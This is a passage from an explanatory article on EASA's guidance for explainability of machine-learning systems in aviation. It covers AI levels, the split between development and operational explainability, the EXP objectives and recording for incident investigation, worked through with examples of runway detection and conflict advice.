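# Explaining aviation AI to its developers and to its users: EASA's development and operational explainability

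## The regulator, its documents and the systems they cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), based in Cologne, is the European Union's civil aviation safety regulator. It certifies aircraft types and equipment, drafts the safety rules that the EU then adopts and, with national authorities, oversees the organisations that build, fly and maintain aircraft or manage air traffic. Since 2021 it has also published guidance on approving systems that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Part of that guidance covers explainability, which means that people should be able to get usable information on how such a system reaches its results, in one form for developers and investigators and another for pilots and controllers. The way EASA approves ordinary software helps explain why it wants this.

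### From written requirements to trained weights

The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval, such as an aircraft manufacturer or a provider of air traffic services. For conventional airborne software, the usual standard is ED-12C, the European equivalent of the American DO-178C, according to *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* from EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the standard. Engineers start from requirements on the whole system, such as "warn the crew when the aircraft leaves its selected altitude". They refine these into requirements on the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. At every step they record links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, or trace a requirement forward to its code and tests. The engineers also measure which parts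 of the code those tests exercised. If no test reaches a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

EASA points out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning that conventional safety assessments do not assign a failure probability to software. Software does not fail at random as hardware can, but either contains an error or does not. Much of the safety argument therefore rests on following a recognised development process, which reduces the risk of an error to an acceptable level.

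A neural network fits badly into this scheme. It is a mathematical function with a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. A very small one looks like this:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the input (the pixel values of an image, for instance), the $W$ and $b$ terms are the weights, and $\phi$ is a simple operation such as replacing every negative number with zero. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, over and over, to reduce the average error on $N$ examples with known answers $y_i$:

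$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $L$ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Networks for image processing have many more layers and often millions of weights.

An applicant can still write and test a top-level requirement, such as that the system must locate a runway to within a given number of metres. But engineers don't derive individual weights from low-level requirements, and reviewers can't say which requirement a weight serves, since most weights contribute a little to most outputs. Test coverage also stops being informative, because the code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and a single image exercises nearly all of it whether the answer is right or wrong.

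In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly wrote that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe what a learned model does, and that nobody can separate the model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. In effect, the training data serve as the low-level requirements, but no one has written down what they require. For example, if every training picture of a snow-covered runway comes from one airport, the network may depend on some feature peculiar to that airport, and no project document will mention it.

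EASA's substitute is learning assurance. EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the result meets its requirements, works on new data (generalisation) and holds up under disturbed or unusual conditions (robustness). Requirements still govern the system as a whole, but below that level the evidence comes more from the data, which must be correct, complete and representative, and from checks on the trained model. The guidance in Issue 02 covers only models that stay frozen after approval and do not keep learning in service. The standard is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

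EASA describes the aim of learning assurance as opening the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable", and a separate part of its framework covers the risk that remains when the box can't be fully opened. It also warns that current technology may fall short of what some of its objectives envisage, so an objective's inclusion in EASA's list is not evidence that anyone knows how to meet it.

### Two systems, and the terms that describe them

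EASA's objectives are numbered statements of what an applicant should achieve. Objective CO-01, for example, is to identify the system's end users and their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The explainability objectives in Issue 02 are numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19. EASA follows many objectives with an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), a provisional account of how an applicant could meet the objective. An end user is a person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. An accident investigator is not an end user, but may need to understand the same system in far more depth.

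An example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. One of the worked use cases in Issue 02 is a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean. It uses a network to find the runway in camera images. A system of this type can work as follows. Ordinary software crops and rescales the camera image. The network then returns the pixel positions of the runway's four corners and a score for whether the image contains a runway. Other ordinary software uses the corners, the known size of the runway and the geometry of the camera to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The pilot sees guidance on a display.

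Those three stages together make up an AI/ML constituent, which EASA defines as a bounded collection of hardware or software items that supports one function of a subsystem. It includes at least one item containing a machine-learning model, along with the conventional processing before and after it. This matters for explanation because wrong guidance may come from either the network's corner positions or the geometry calculated from them, and only the corner positions are hard to inspect.

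Every such constituent has an operational design domain (ODD), the specified range and distribution of conditions in which it should work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which an applicant might state as "daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility". That description is too coarse for collecting training data, so the ODD refines it into parameters such as distance, approach angle, brightness, blur and the apparent size of the runway in the picture. These parameters can depend on one another. For example, the permitted distance might shrink as visibility falls. Engineers use the ODD during development to decide which data to gather, and in service they can monitor incoming data against it. If the ODD contains only daylight, good test results inside it are little evidence of how the constituent would perform on an approach at night.

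The second system advises air traffic controllers on conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to come closer than the minimum separation, which in en-route airspace commonly means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time. The adviser uses positions, speeds and flight plans to propose a resolution, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees to the right, and the controller accepts, changes or ignores it. This adviser is not one of the use cases in Issue 02. A conflict usually has several safe resolutions, a problem that mostly does not arise with the runway network because a developer can score it against the runway's true position. A controller who would have turned the other aircraft therefore cannot conclude that the adviser is wrong, and may well want to know why it proposed this resolution.

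The guidance that applies also depends on how the developer trains the adviser. Issue 02 covers supervised learning, in which the adviser would learn from labelled examples, such as past conflicts paired with the resolutions that controllers chose. In reinforcement learning, the adviser would try out resolutions in a simulator and receive rewards for good outcomes. Issue 02 leaves that method to its successor.

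### The AI levels

How much an applicant has to show depends partly on how much authority the system has. EASA sorts systems into six AI levels. The examples below come from Issue 02, except the Level 3B drone, which is only an illustration.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the end user in acquiring or analysing information | Full | A tool predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
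| 1B | Supports the end user's choice between options | Full | A tool suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or amends |
| 2A | Takes decisions or carries out actions under the end user's direction | Full | At decision height the system continues an automatic landing or breaks it off, and the pilot can overrule it |
| 2B | Takes some decisions with relative independence and shares tasks with the end user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot works with a reduced crew and reallocates tasks by spoken exchange |
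| 3A | Decides and acts, while the end user intervenes when an alert calls for it | Limited | One operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None | A drone completes its flight with nobody supervising |

The conflict adviser belongs at Level 1B, because it offers a course of action and the controller decides. The runway network is harder to classify. If the system only shows the pilot an estimated position, the definitions point to Level 1A. If the same network, with the same weights, fed a system that flew the landing itself, with the pilot able to go around at any moment, the level would be 2A. The level describes the relation between the complete system and its end user, and does not depend on how complicated or opaque the model is.

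A system's level also stays fixed, unlike levels of automation, which can change between phases of flight. It reflects the system's highest capability, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also lists a Level 0 for automated gathering and analysis of information with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decisions.

A system's AI level is separate from its criticality, the harm that a failure could do. Aviation engineers express criticality through assurance levels, which for airborne hardware and software items start at A, the most demanding. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at level A or B, and for unsupervised learning (training without labelled answers) only those with items at level D. Equivalent limits apply on the ground. A low AI level is therefore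 not enough to make a system approvable. For example, a runway display at Level 1A would still fall outside the guidance if its safety assessment put the network at level B.

### What the documents are and what force they have

Four documents contain the objectives, and as of early December 2026 none of them is binding law. Issue 01 of the concept paper, from December 2021, covered only Level 1. EASA described its contents as a first set of usable objectives that did not yet amount to definitive or detailed guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, refined the Level 1 material, added Level 2, and kept the disclaimer almost word for word.

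Although the concept paper is non-binding, EASA can refer to it in an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document in which it settles a particular question with an applicant. The paper then matters in practice to that applicant. Anyone building such a system also has little other guidance, and EASA offers the paper to help prepare approvals until formal rules exist.

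Rulemaking task RMT.0742 covers those rules. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis for the work. They divide the work into a general framework, generic compliance material for it, and two rounds of adaptation to particular fields of aviation. The list of rules to amend has seventeen entries, including initial airworthiness, aircrew licensing, drones and aerodromes.

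The first product of the task was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the general law on AI. An NPA is a consultation draft, so its text can change before EASA adopts anything. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still outstanding. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposed amendment in 2026 that would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each field. In September, Ryan still described it as forthcoming.

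EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and represented knowledge instead of learned weights. EASA (2026) announced it as the last concept paper planned in its current roadmap. It has the weakest standing of the four because it is a draft of guidance that would not be binding even in final form. On 5 December 2026, EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version, so Issue 02 remains the latest finished text and the one the rulemaking builds on.

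EUROCAE and SAE, its American counterpart, are preparing a joint industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA intends to draw partly on this work to complete its anticipated MOC, so filling some of the gaps in Issue 02 depends on it. Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. By 5 December there was no public sign that the standard had come out.

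## How EASA divides explainability between two audiences

EASA has one definition of AI explainability for everyone who might want an explanation, from the engineer who trained a network to the pilot who follows its guidance. It sorts these people into two audiences and writes separate objectives for each, though some people belong to both. The definition has barely changed since 2021, but EASA has rearranged the framework around it.

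### The definition, part by part

In Issue 02, EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI/ML application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. EASA calls the information itself an explanation. So the conflict adviser can be explainable even if its display shows no explanation for most of the day, as long as it can give the controller a suitable one when needed.

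Suppose the adviser proposes turning aircraft A ten degrees to the right. A printout of every number inside the network would show how the proposal came about, but no controller could understand it. "The network gave most weight to A's ground speed" is understandable and may be true, but it isn't relevant enough because it hardly helps the controller decide whether to accept the turn. "Turning B instead would create a conflict with C" is more useful, provided it appears before the controller has to give the instruction. The right level of detail also depends on the reader. One sentence may be enough for a controller handling twelve aircraft but far too little for the engineer who has to correct the network.

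"Reliable" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the system gives the same explanation whenever the same situation arises, or that the explanation matches what the network actually computed, which researchers call faithfulness. An adviser that filled in the same plausible template every time would be consistent but might never be faithful. In Issue 01, EASA included reliability in its list of attributes for judging explanations to end users. In Issue 02, it replaced reliability with validity, which at least suggests the second meaning, but the definition still uses "reliable".

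Taken literally, the definition covers only how a system produces its results, but several of EASA's explainability objectives go further. They include indicating the system's confidence and checking whether its inputs lie inside the operational design domain. A low confidence reading from the runway network is useful to a pilot but doesn't explain how the network found the runway. EASA's 2026 conference paper describes explainability more broadly, as information for understanding a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". This description fits the objectives better, since confidence and operating conditions both concern limitations.

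### Four groups of roles, two kinds of explainability

EASA starts from four groups of people whose roles create a need for explanations. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Group in Issue 02 | Examples EASA gives | Kind of explainability | A question they might have |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who develop the application | Systems and software engineers, data scientists | Development | Does the runway network depend on a feature found at only one airport? |
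| People who approve it | Certification and national supervisory authorities | Development | Do its errors cluster in conditions that the tests barely covered? |
| People who work with it | Flight crew, air traffic controllers | Operational | Why turn this aircraft and not the other one? |
| People who analyse what it did | Maintenance staff, safety investigators | Development | What did the network receive and return in the last minute before touchdown? |

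EASA calls the kind of explainability that serves three of the groups "development and post-ops explainability", or development explainability for short. It is the information that makes a machine-learning model interpretable. Operational explainability is understandable information for the end user about how the system reached its results. Besides serving different audiences, the first concerns the model, while the second concerns the complete system, including the conventional software around the model.

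EASA justifies putting three groups together by their shared interest in "a very detailed level of transparency" on the inner workings of the system. The needs it lists for them are to:

- develop a trustworthy system
- establish causal relationships between the model's inputs and outputs
- find the model's boundaries and help to fix it
- expose undesirable bias in the data or the model
- identify and explain errors, or poor performance in some areas of the input space
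- support certification and oversight
- support continuous analysis of the system's behaviour
- support the investigation of accidents and incidents.

The list for end users is much shorter. Explanations should contribute to their trust and help them anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions and actions.

Trust is the exception here, because a good explanation can reduce it. EASA acknowledges that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. It treats explanation as only one influence on trust, alongside the user's training, previous experience with the system and whether its decisions match what the user expected. An explanation that leads a controller to reject a bad proposal has worked, but a questionnaire on trust might record it as a failure. Anticipation is easier to test, because an experimenter can show controllers a new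 conflict, ask them what the adviser will propose, and compare their answers with its output.

A more technical distinction, based on what an explanation describes, only partly matches the division between audiences. An item-level explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by showing which visual patterns the runway network responds to. An output-level explanation covers a single result, for example why the network misplaced a runway corner on one approach. EASA expects item-level explanations to serve mainly the development audience, while output-level ones can serve everyone. An accident investigator and a pilot may both want to know why the network produced a particular output, though the investigator will want much more detail. EASA also lets applicants meet some of the operational objectives with the explanation methods they chose for development.

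### From one building block to two

In 2021, explainability was one of four building blocks in EASA's framework. The others were trustworthiness analysis (which includes the safety, security and ethics assessments), learning assurance, and safety risk mitigation. In Issue 01, EASA already distinguished the two kinds of explainability but covered them one after the other in the same chapter. It named only three groups of roles and left out the people who approve systems. Issue 02 gave these certifiers their own group, but they were not a new audience, because the Issue 01 chapter had already mentioned the certification authority as needing explanations. Issue 02 also added certification and accident investigation to the list of needs.

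EASA (2023) separated the two kinds of explainability in the consultation draft of Issue 02, published on 24 February 2023. It put development explainability in a block called AI assurance and operational explainability in one called human factors for AI. EASA kept this arrangement in the final text, where the AI assurance block also contains learning assurance and the recording of operational data. The human factors block opens with operational explainability and then covers teamwork between people and AI, styles of interaction, and the handling of errors and failures. EASA still numbers the objectives in one sequence across both blocks, with EXP-01 to EXP-09 under AI assurance and the rest under human factors.

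EASA attributes the move to its work on Level 2. When a pilot and a system work as a team, the system has to explain its outputs, but the two also have to divide the work and recover from each other's mistakes. Development explainability has more in common with testing a trained model. EASA regards learning assurance as a prerequisite for it and calls explainability "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance. But EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough, so the development explainability objectives have to supplement it.

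EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every AI level and to vary mainly with criticality. The need for operational explainability depends much more on the AI level. For example, an applicant with a Level 1A runway display at assurance level C would have to provide insight into the network but no special explanations for the pilot.

Some functions don't fit neatly into this arrangement. EASA places the confidence indication and the monitoring of operating conditions under AI assurance, although a pilot may have to react to them. It addresses this with a cross-reference stating that monitoring results can contribute to operational explainability. A manufacturer that assigned one block to its machine-learning engineers and the other to its cockpit designers would still have to make sure that someone turned the monitor's output into something a pilot could use.

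EASA has published less on where the two kinds of explainability will appear in the rules. In its summary of NPA 2025-07, EASA does not mention explainability. According to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal's areas of focus include AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA wants systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Issue 02 also places its explainability objectives under AI assurance and human factors. This overlap suggests continuity but doesn't establish where any objective has gone.

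During the consultation, an EASA representative also presented possible changes to the ethics objectives. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller moved the risk of overreliance to human factors and "interaction with AI" to the explainability objectives. EASA evidently still saw explainability as a category to which it could add topics.

By September 2026 explainability again had its own heading, at least in EASA's summary for Asia-Pacific authorities. EASA lists "transparency and explainability" there as a theme beside AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and identifies users, organisations and authorities as the audience for it. This is weak evidence of another reorganisation, because the paper is an introduction for foreign regulators and EASA advises them to consider the themes together. The questions EASA suggests to them still separate the audiences. Those on the human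 role include how an applicant deals with explanations, while others cover the documentation, test evidence and expertise the authority itself needs.

### What each AI level adds for the end user

In Issue 02, EASA describes how much it expects human-system interaction to change at each AI level, and what explanations the end user will need as a result.

| AI level | Change in interaction | Purpose of explanations for the end user |
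|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | Nothing beyond existing interface design rules |
| 1B | Medium | To help the end user decide or act on the system's output |
| 2A | Medium | To let the end user cooperate with a system that decides and acts |
| 2B | High | To let the end user collaborate, negotiate and argue towards a common goal |
| 3A | Very high | To let the end user override a decision when necessary |
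| 3B | Not applicable | None, because there is no end user |

The grades describe how much the interaction changes, so a system with more authority need not give longer explanations. For both forms of Level 2, EASA expects designers to weigh operational needs and detail against the mental effort of absorbing the information. For Level 3A, it says only that the end user will need an appropriate level of "explanation or information". EASA gives conflict detection and resolution in air traffic management as an example of Level 2A, which the conflict adviser would reach if it began to issue instructions itself.

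EASA exempts Level 1A because it expects these systems to leave the end user's work unchanged. In the cockpit, the existing rule is CS 25.1302, from EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes. It requires a flight deck design that doesn't invite crew errors and that helps the crew manage the errors they still make. The accompanying guidance covers controls, the presentation of information, error management and system behaviour, including when a system should show what it is doing. EASA and industry developed the guidance for conventional automation, but EASA considers it a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. Helicopters have an equivalent requirement.

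Air traffic control has no such rule. EASA notes that the EU regulation on air traffic management covers matters such as fatigue and stress but has no human factors requirements for equipment design. Providers must assess the safety of a change, including its human elements, but this is less than a full assessment of how well people can work with the new tool. EASA refers applicants to existing assessment methods from SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme, and from Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental air traffic management organisation. One of EASA's examples of Level 1A is a tool that checks climb profiles for conflicts for controllers, and the existing rules cover much less of its human factors than they do for a cockpit display.

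The premise that nothing changes at Level 1A is also questionable. A controller may use a learned climb predictor exactly as they used the older calculation it replaces, but the predictor may go wrong in situations where the calculation did not, and its display may look just as normal. EASA's development objectives partly address this, since they still apply at Level 1A and include monitoring and confidence. But they mostly concern what the system can measure, and someone still has to decide what to show the controller.

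Level 3B systems have no end user, so they don't need operational explainability, but they still need development explainability. Engineers still have to find faults, and investigators have to explain accidents. People who don't operate the system may also have to respond to it. For example, a controller whose airspace includes an unsupervised drone would want to anticipate its next turn. In a presentation on the planned scope of Issue 03, EASA listed human-AI supervision as the new concept for Level 3A and safety risk mitigation as the new concept for unsupervised automation.

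### People on both sides of the line

Maintenance staff appear in both of EASA's audiences. EASA lists them, along with safety investigators, among the people who analyse what an application did in operation, but it also names maintenance engineers as end users. Their role depends on the system. An engineer who uses an AI tool to look for damage in ultrasonic images is that tool's end user. When the same engineer examines an aircraft's runway display that has malfunctioned, they are analysing a system that someone else was using.

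Even then, the engineer may not want the deep insight that EASA attributes to the development audience. An engineer deciding whether to replace a camera needs to know whether the fault lies in the lens, the computer or the network, and would have little use for an account of the network's internal features. The first development objective leaves some room for this, because it has applicants list the people who need explanations, along with their roles and expected expertise. Giving everyone in the development audience the same material would defeat the purpose of the list.

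Certifiers deal with both kinds of explainability. They need insight into the model to judge whether it is safe, and they also have to judge the explanations it gives to pilots. Tests with pilots can show that they read a message correctly and act on it in time, but not that the message is true. If the conflict adviser displays "turning B would create a conflict with C", a controller may find that clear and persuasive even when the network's proposal had nothing to do with C. To check whether the message is true, the certifier has to compare it with what the network computed, which requires development explainability. The two kinds therefore depend on each other most when an operational explanation describes the model's reasons.

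A remote supervisor of several aircraft is clearly an end user, but can't easily use the explanations a pilot might get. If ten drones each make one decision a minute that deserves an explanation, the supervisor has six seconds for each and no time for anything else. The supervisor first needs to know which aircraft requires attention, then why. It would also help to know in advance where the system tends to fail, which is closer to a developer's interest in the model's boundaries than to a pilot's interest in a single decision. When EASA released Proposed Issue 03, it acknowledged that Level 3 makes possible new types of operation in which the end user may be remote or absent. EASA also counts the room supervisor in a control centre as an end user. That supervisor has a milder form of the problem, because he or she is responsible for controllers who use the adviser but may not work with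 its proposals directly.

### Other ways to divide the audience

The certification workgroup of DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable AI, also started from the recipient of the explanation. Its 2021 white paper, which EASA cites in Issue 02, examines the need for explainability by category of user or consumer.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on methods for explaining AI systems, uses a wider and looser list of stakeholders. It names academia, industry, policy makers and end users, and leaves the list open. These categories mostly group people by sector. "Industry" could include the company that trains the runway network, the airline that flies with it and the workshop that repairs it, while accident investigators have no obvious place. A broad list is reasonable for a document that covers AI in every field, but EASA's division is more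 useful to an aviation applicant because it is based on what people have to do with the system, though it barely distinguishes between groups within the large development audience.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) divides that audience further. It describes EASA's scheme as having three kinds of explainability: one for developers, one for end users, and a post-operational one for governance and maintenance within organisations. EASA has only two, so this is a loose reading, but there is a good argument for the third kind. A developer who doubts the runway network can run it again on any image, change the brightness or cover part of the runway, and see how its output changes. An investigator may have the same network and tools, but can explain what happened on a particular approach only if the aircraft recorded enough of the network's input.

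## What developers, certifiers and investigators must be able to find out

Recording comes last in EASA's sequence of development objectives. Before that, the applicant works out who needs explanations, what each of them needs explained, and which methods could explain it.

### From people to methods

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone except end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. EASA includes assumptions about training, qualifications and skills, so an entry that reads only "accident investigator" is too thin. The applicant has to decide whether this investigator can run a neural network and inspect its intermediate values, or will need a specialist's help. EXP-02 is then to characterise what each person or group needs explained, and EXP-03 is to identify and document methods that meet those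 needs. For the runway network, part of the result might look like this:

| Who (EXP-01) | Need (EXP-02) | Method (EXP-03) |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist who trains networks daily | Find out whether the network relies on features found at only a few airports | Search for the images that raise the runway score most |
| Certification specialist with basic training in machine learning | Check that the corner positions depend on the runway and not its surroundings | Maps of the pixels that influenced each corner, for a sample of approaches |
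| Safety investigator who relies on the developer to run the network | Find out why one corner was wrong on one approach | Replay of the recorded images, with parts of them altered |

The wording of EXP-02 doesn't fit investigators well, because it covers the explainability "necessary to support the development and learning assurance processes", and investigators start work after both. The narrow wording is probably an oversight, since EASA elsewhere names accident investigation as a purpose of this kind of explainability.

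In the anticipated MOC for EXP-02, EASA names three goals that the explanations should at least support, but doesn't define them. One of these, "strengthening the input-output link", partly makes up for the lost trace between requirements and code, because reviewers can still look for evidence that an output depends on the right part of the input. For example, the four corners in the output should shift ten pixels to the right if an engineer shifts the runway by that much in a test image, but should stay where they are if the engineer paints over a hangar.

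The next goal is detecting residual bias "in the trained and/or inference model". Residual bias is what remains after applicants have looked for bias in the training data, as they are already required to do. The trained model is the version on the developer's computers, and the inference model is the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware, often by storing the weights with fewer digits. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. An applicant who explains only the trained model therefore also has to show that the explanation holds for the inference model.

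Showing that a network has no unintended behaviours is much harder, because the claim covers every input the network could receive. Even among small grey-scale images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are $256^{262{,}144}$ possibilities. An explanation method may uncover an unintended behaviour, such as a high runway score for a straight canal. If it uncovers none, there may be none, or the engineers may have looked at the wrong images. The MOC reasonably requires explanations only to support this goal.

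### Explaining the model and explaining one output

EASA expects applicants to make clear whether an explanation is about the machine-learning item itself or one of its outputs. Its examples of methods come from a project with Daedalean, which *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes. They mainly suit convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small pattern detectors, called filters, across them. At item level, engineers can display the filters, generate artificial images that represent what the network has learned, or search for the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen part of it. At output level, they can approximate the network near one input with a simpler model, display its internal activity for that input, or draw a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output.

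An item-level method might show that part of the runway network responds strongly to long parallel edges. Engineers would still not know whether that part affected the network's output on a particular approach. A saliency map for that approach might highlight the edge of a taxiway, but they couldn't tell from it whether this happens on one approach in ten or one in a million. They can draw many such maps and look for a pattern, but they would learn little about how the network behaves at dusk from five hundred maps of daylight approaches.

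Under EXP-03, applicants document methods at item "and/or" output level, so they may document only one kind. That looks too permissive for the goals in EXP-02, because output-level methods suit the link between input and output, whereas bias and unintended behaviour are properties of the whole model. EASA also sets no threshold for how good a method must be. It calls the listed methods illustrative and expects research to produce best practices, which it could use to write further objectives or means of compliance.

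EASA's list is even less help with the conflict adviser, because it contains nothing specific to the kind of data the adviser takes as input, which is positions, speeds and flight plans. An item-level explanation might be a chart of how the proposed turn changes as one aircraft's speed varies and everything else stays constant.

### What learning assurance and explanation do for each other

EASA's view that explainability is impractical without learning assurance makes sense for the runway network. A saliency map might highlight the runway's painted edge lines on a test image. If the network has located 99.9% of runways correctly in a well-chosen test set, the map is a plausible account of how it does so. Without that measurement, the map describes only one image, and the network may fail on the next. Learning assurance also establishes which data and which version of the network the explanation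 concerns.

Explanations can also reveal when a network gets correct answers for a bad reason, which good test results can hide. In the earlier example, the photographs of snow-covered runways all came from one airport, and a test set drawn from the same collection has the same flaw. The network can depend on that airport's control tower and still pass. An engineer who sees that saliency maps highlight the tower has found a fault that the accuracy figure did not show, and can collect snowy images from other airports to confirm it.

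The developer measures performance, uses explanations to look for suspicious dependencies, then changes the data or adds tests and measures again, so the dependence isn't viciously circular. Explanation's contribution to this loop is less certain. When EASA and Daedalean began the CoDANN II project in 2020, Cima and colleagues set out to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any". EASA has since accepted that there are gaps, conceding that learning assurance may leave a complex network's inner design opaque, but it has not established that explanation methods can fill them.

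### Recording, and who uses the recordings

Objective EXP-09 is to provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its end user. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data.

| Use | Who does it | Purpose | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational safety monitoring | The organisation that uses the system, or someone acting for it | Assess whether operations are safe and mitigations work | Not needed |
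| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant, or someone acting for it | Detect departures from expected behaviour and problems with users or other systems | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | The official safety investigators | Reconstruct the sequence of events | Needed if the system is airborne |

An airline could handle the first use through flight data monitoring, the programme under which operators of some large aeroplanes collect and analyse data from routine flights. The applicant has a broader interest. If many airlines start flying the runway display into hazier airports than the ODD assumed, individual flights may not look alarming, but the inputs as a whole have drifted from the conditions in which the developer tested the network. Official investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to establish blame. EASA allows one recorder to serve several uses and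 often prefers the AI-based system to send its data to a dedicated recorder.

Five anticipated MOC specify the details. Under MOC EXP-09-1, recording starts automatically no later than the system does and continues at least until the system stops.

MOC EXP-09-2 and 09-3 cover both kinds of routine monitoring. The data must be enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour, determine the nature, time and severity of each one, reconstruct the inputs and outputs during it and if possible before it, and follow trends. The people entitled to the data need timely and complete access, and tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse. Detecting a deviation is hard because nothing on board the aircraft indicates the true position of the runway's corners. The airline or applicant would have to compare the display with an independent measurement, such as a satellite navigation track,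 so the data must include that measurement too.

MOC EXP-09-4 and 09-5 cover accidents. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find any relevant unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA accepts that this may require voice recordings or even images of what the user did at the workstation. For the conflict adviser, that could mean recording whether the controller had opened the explanation for a proposal before rejecting it. The memory must keep its data for long periods without power. On an aircraft, it must also survive a crash, and investigators must be able to find it afterwards.

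Under EXP-08, the applicant also records the outputs of three monitors, which check that inputs lie inside the ODD, that outputs stay within performance limits and that confidence is high enough. EASA adds these outputs to the data for routine monitoring under MOC EXP-09-2 but doesn't list them in the accident MOC. An applicant with two recorders could therefore follow the wording and leave them off the crash-protected one. But an investigator would want to know whether a monitor gave a warning in the last minute before an accident, and the general clause on unexpected behaviour probably covers such warnings.

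### A misplaced runway

Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and the camera's focal length, expressed in pixels, is 1,600. Software can then estimate the distance $d$ to the start of the runway from its apparent width $w$ in pixels:

$$d = \frac{1600 \times 45}{w}$$

At 2,400 metres, the near end of the runway spans 30 pixels. (A real system would use all four corners, but the width is enough to show the problem.) Paved shoulders widen the pavement to 60 metres. On one wet afternoon, the network places the two near corners at the outer edges of the shoulders, each five pixels too far out. This makes the runway 40 pixels wide, so the software calculates a distance of 1,800 metres and the display shows the aircraft 600 metres too close. The pilot notices a mismatch with another instrument and breaks off the approach.

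To reconstruct this event, an investigator needs:

- the camera images with their times and exposure settings
- the aircraft's position from a source that doesn't use the camera, to establish that the display was wrong
- the runway width that the software used, because a database entry of 34 metres would have produced almost the same false distance from perfectly placed corners
- the corner positions and runway score that the network returned
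- the outputs of the monitors and the confidence indication
- what the display showed, and what the pilot did and said
- the exact versions of the network and the software around it.

Some of this goes beyond the wording of the MOC. EASA asks for the inputs and outputs of the whole AI-based system, and the corner positions are internal to it. An investigator could recover them by rerunning the images through the network, but only with the right version on equivalent hardware, and the recording MOC don't mention versions.

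The images also take a lot of storage. A grey-scale camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and ten frames a second produces about 21 megabytes a second, or 2.5 gigabytes in a two-minute approach, whereas a conventional flight data recorder typically stores a few kilobytes a second. Compression would make the images smaller, but it usually changes pixel values, so the network might not make the same mistake on the compressed images.

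If everything was recorded and the replay works, the network again returns a width of 40 pixels, and the software again turns this into 1,800 metres using the correct runway width. The investigator now knows what happened and where the error arose, and can rule out the database, the geometry and the display. But the investigator still doesn't know why the network returned that width, because several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs. The people who labelled the training images may have marked the outer edge of the pavement at airports with shoulders, in which case the network did what it learned to do. The training images may have contained no shoulders at all, so the outermost edge was always the right one. Or the network may normally rely on the painted edge lines, which were hard to see on the wet surface.

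Each possibility has a different remedy: correcting the labels, collecting more images or excluding wet runways from the ODD. The investigator cannot tell from the recording alone which possibility is correct. The developer could brighten the painted lines in the images and see whether the corners move inwards, or test the network on dry runways with shoulders. Someone would also have to check the training images and the labellers' instructions, which are not on the aircraft. EXP-09 is about the data necessary to "explain" behaviour, but its MOC describe only what is needed to reconstruct it. Explaining it also depends on the methods from EXP-03 and on the developer having kept its data.

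### Whether certification needs explanations at all

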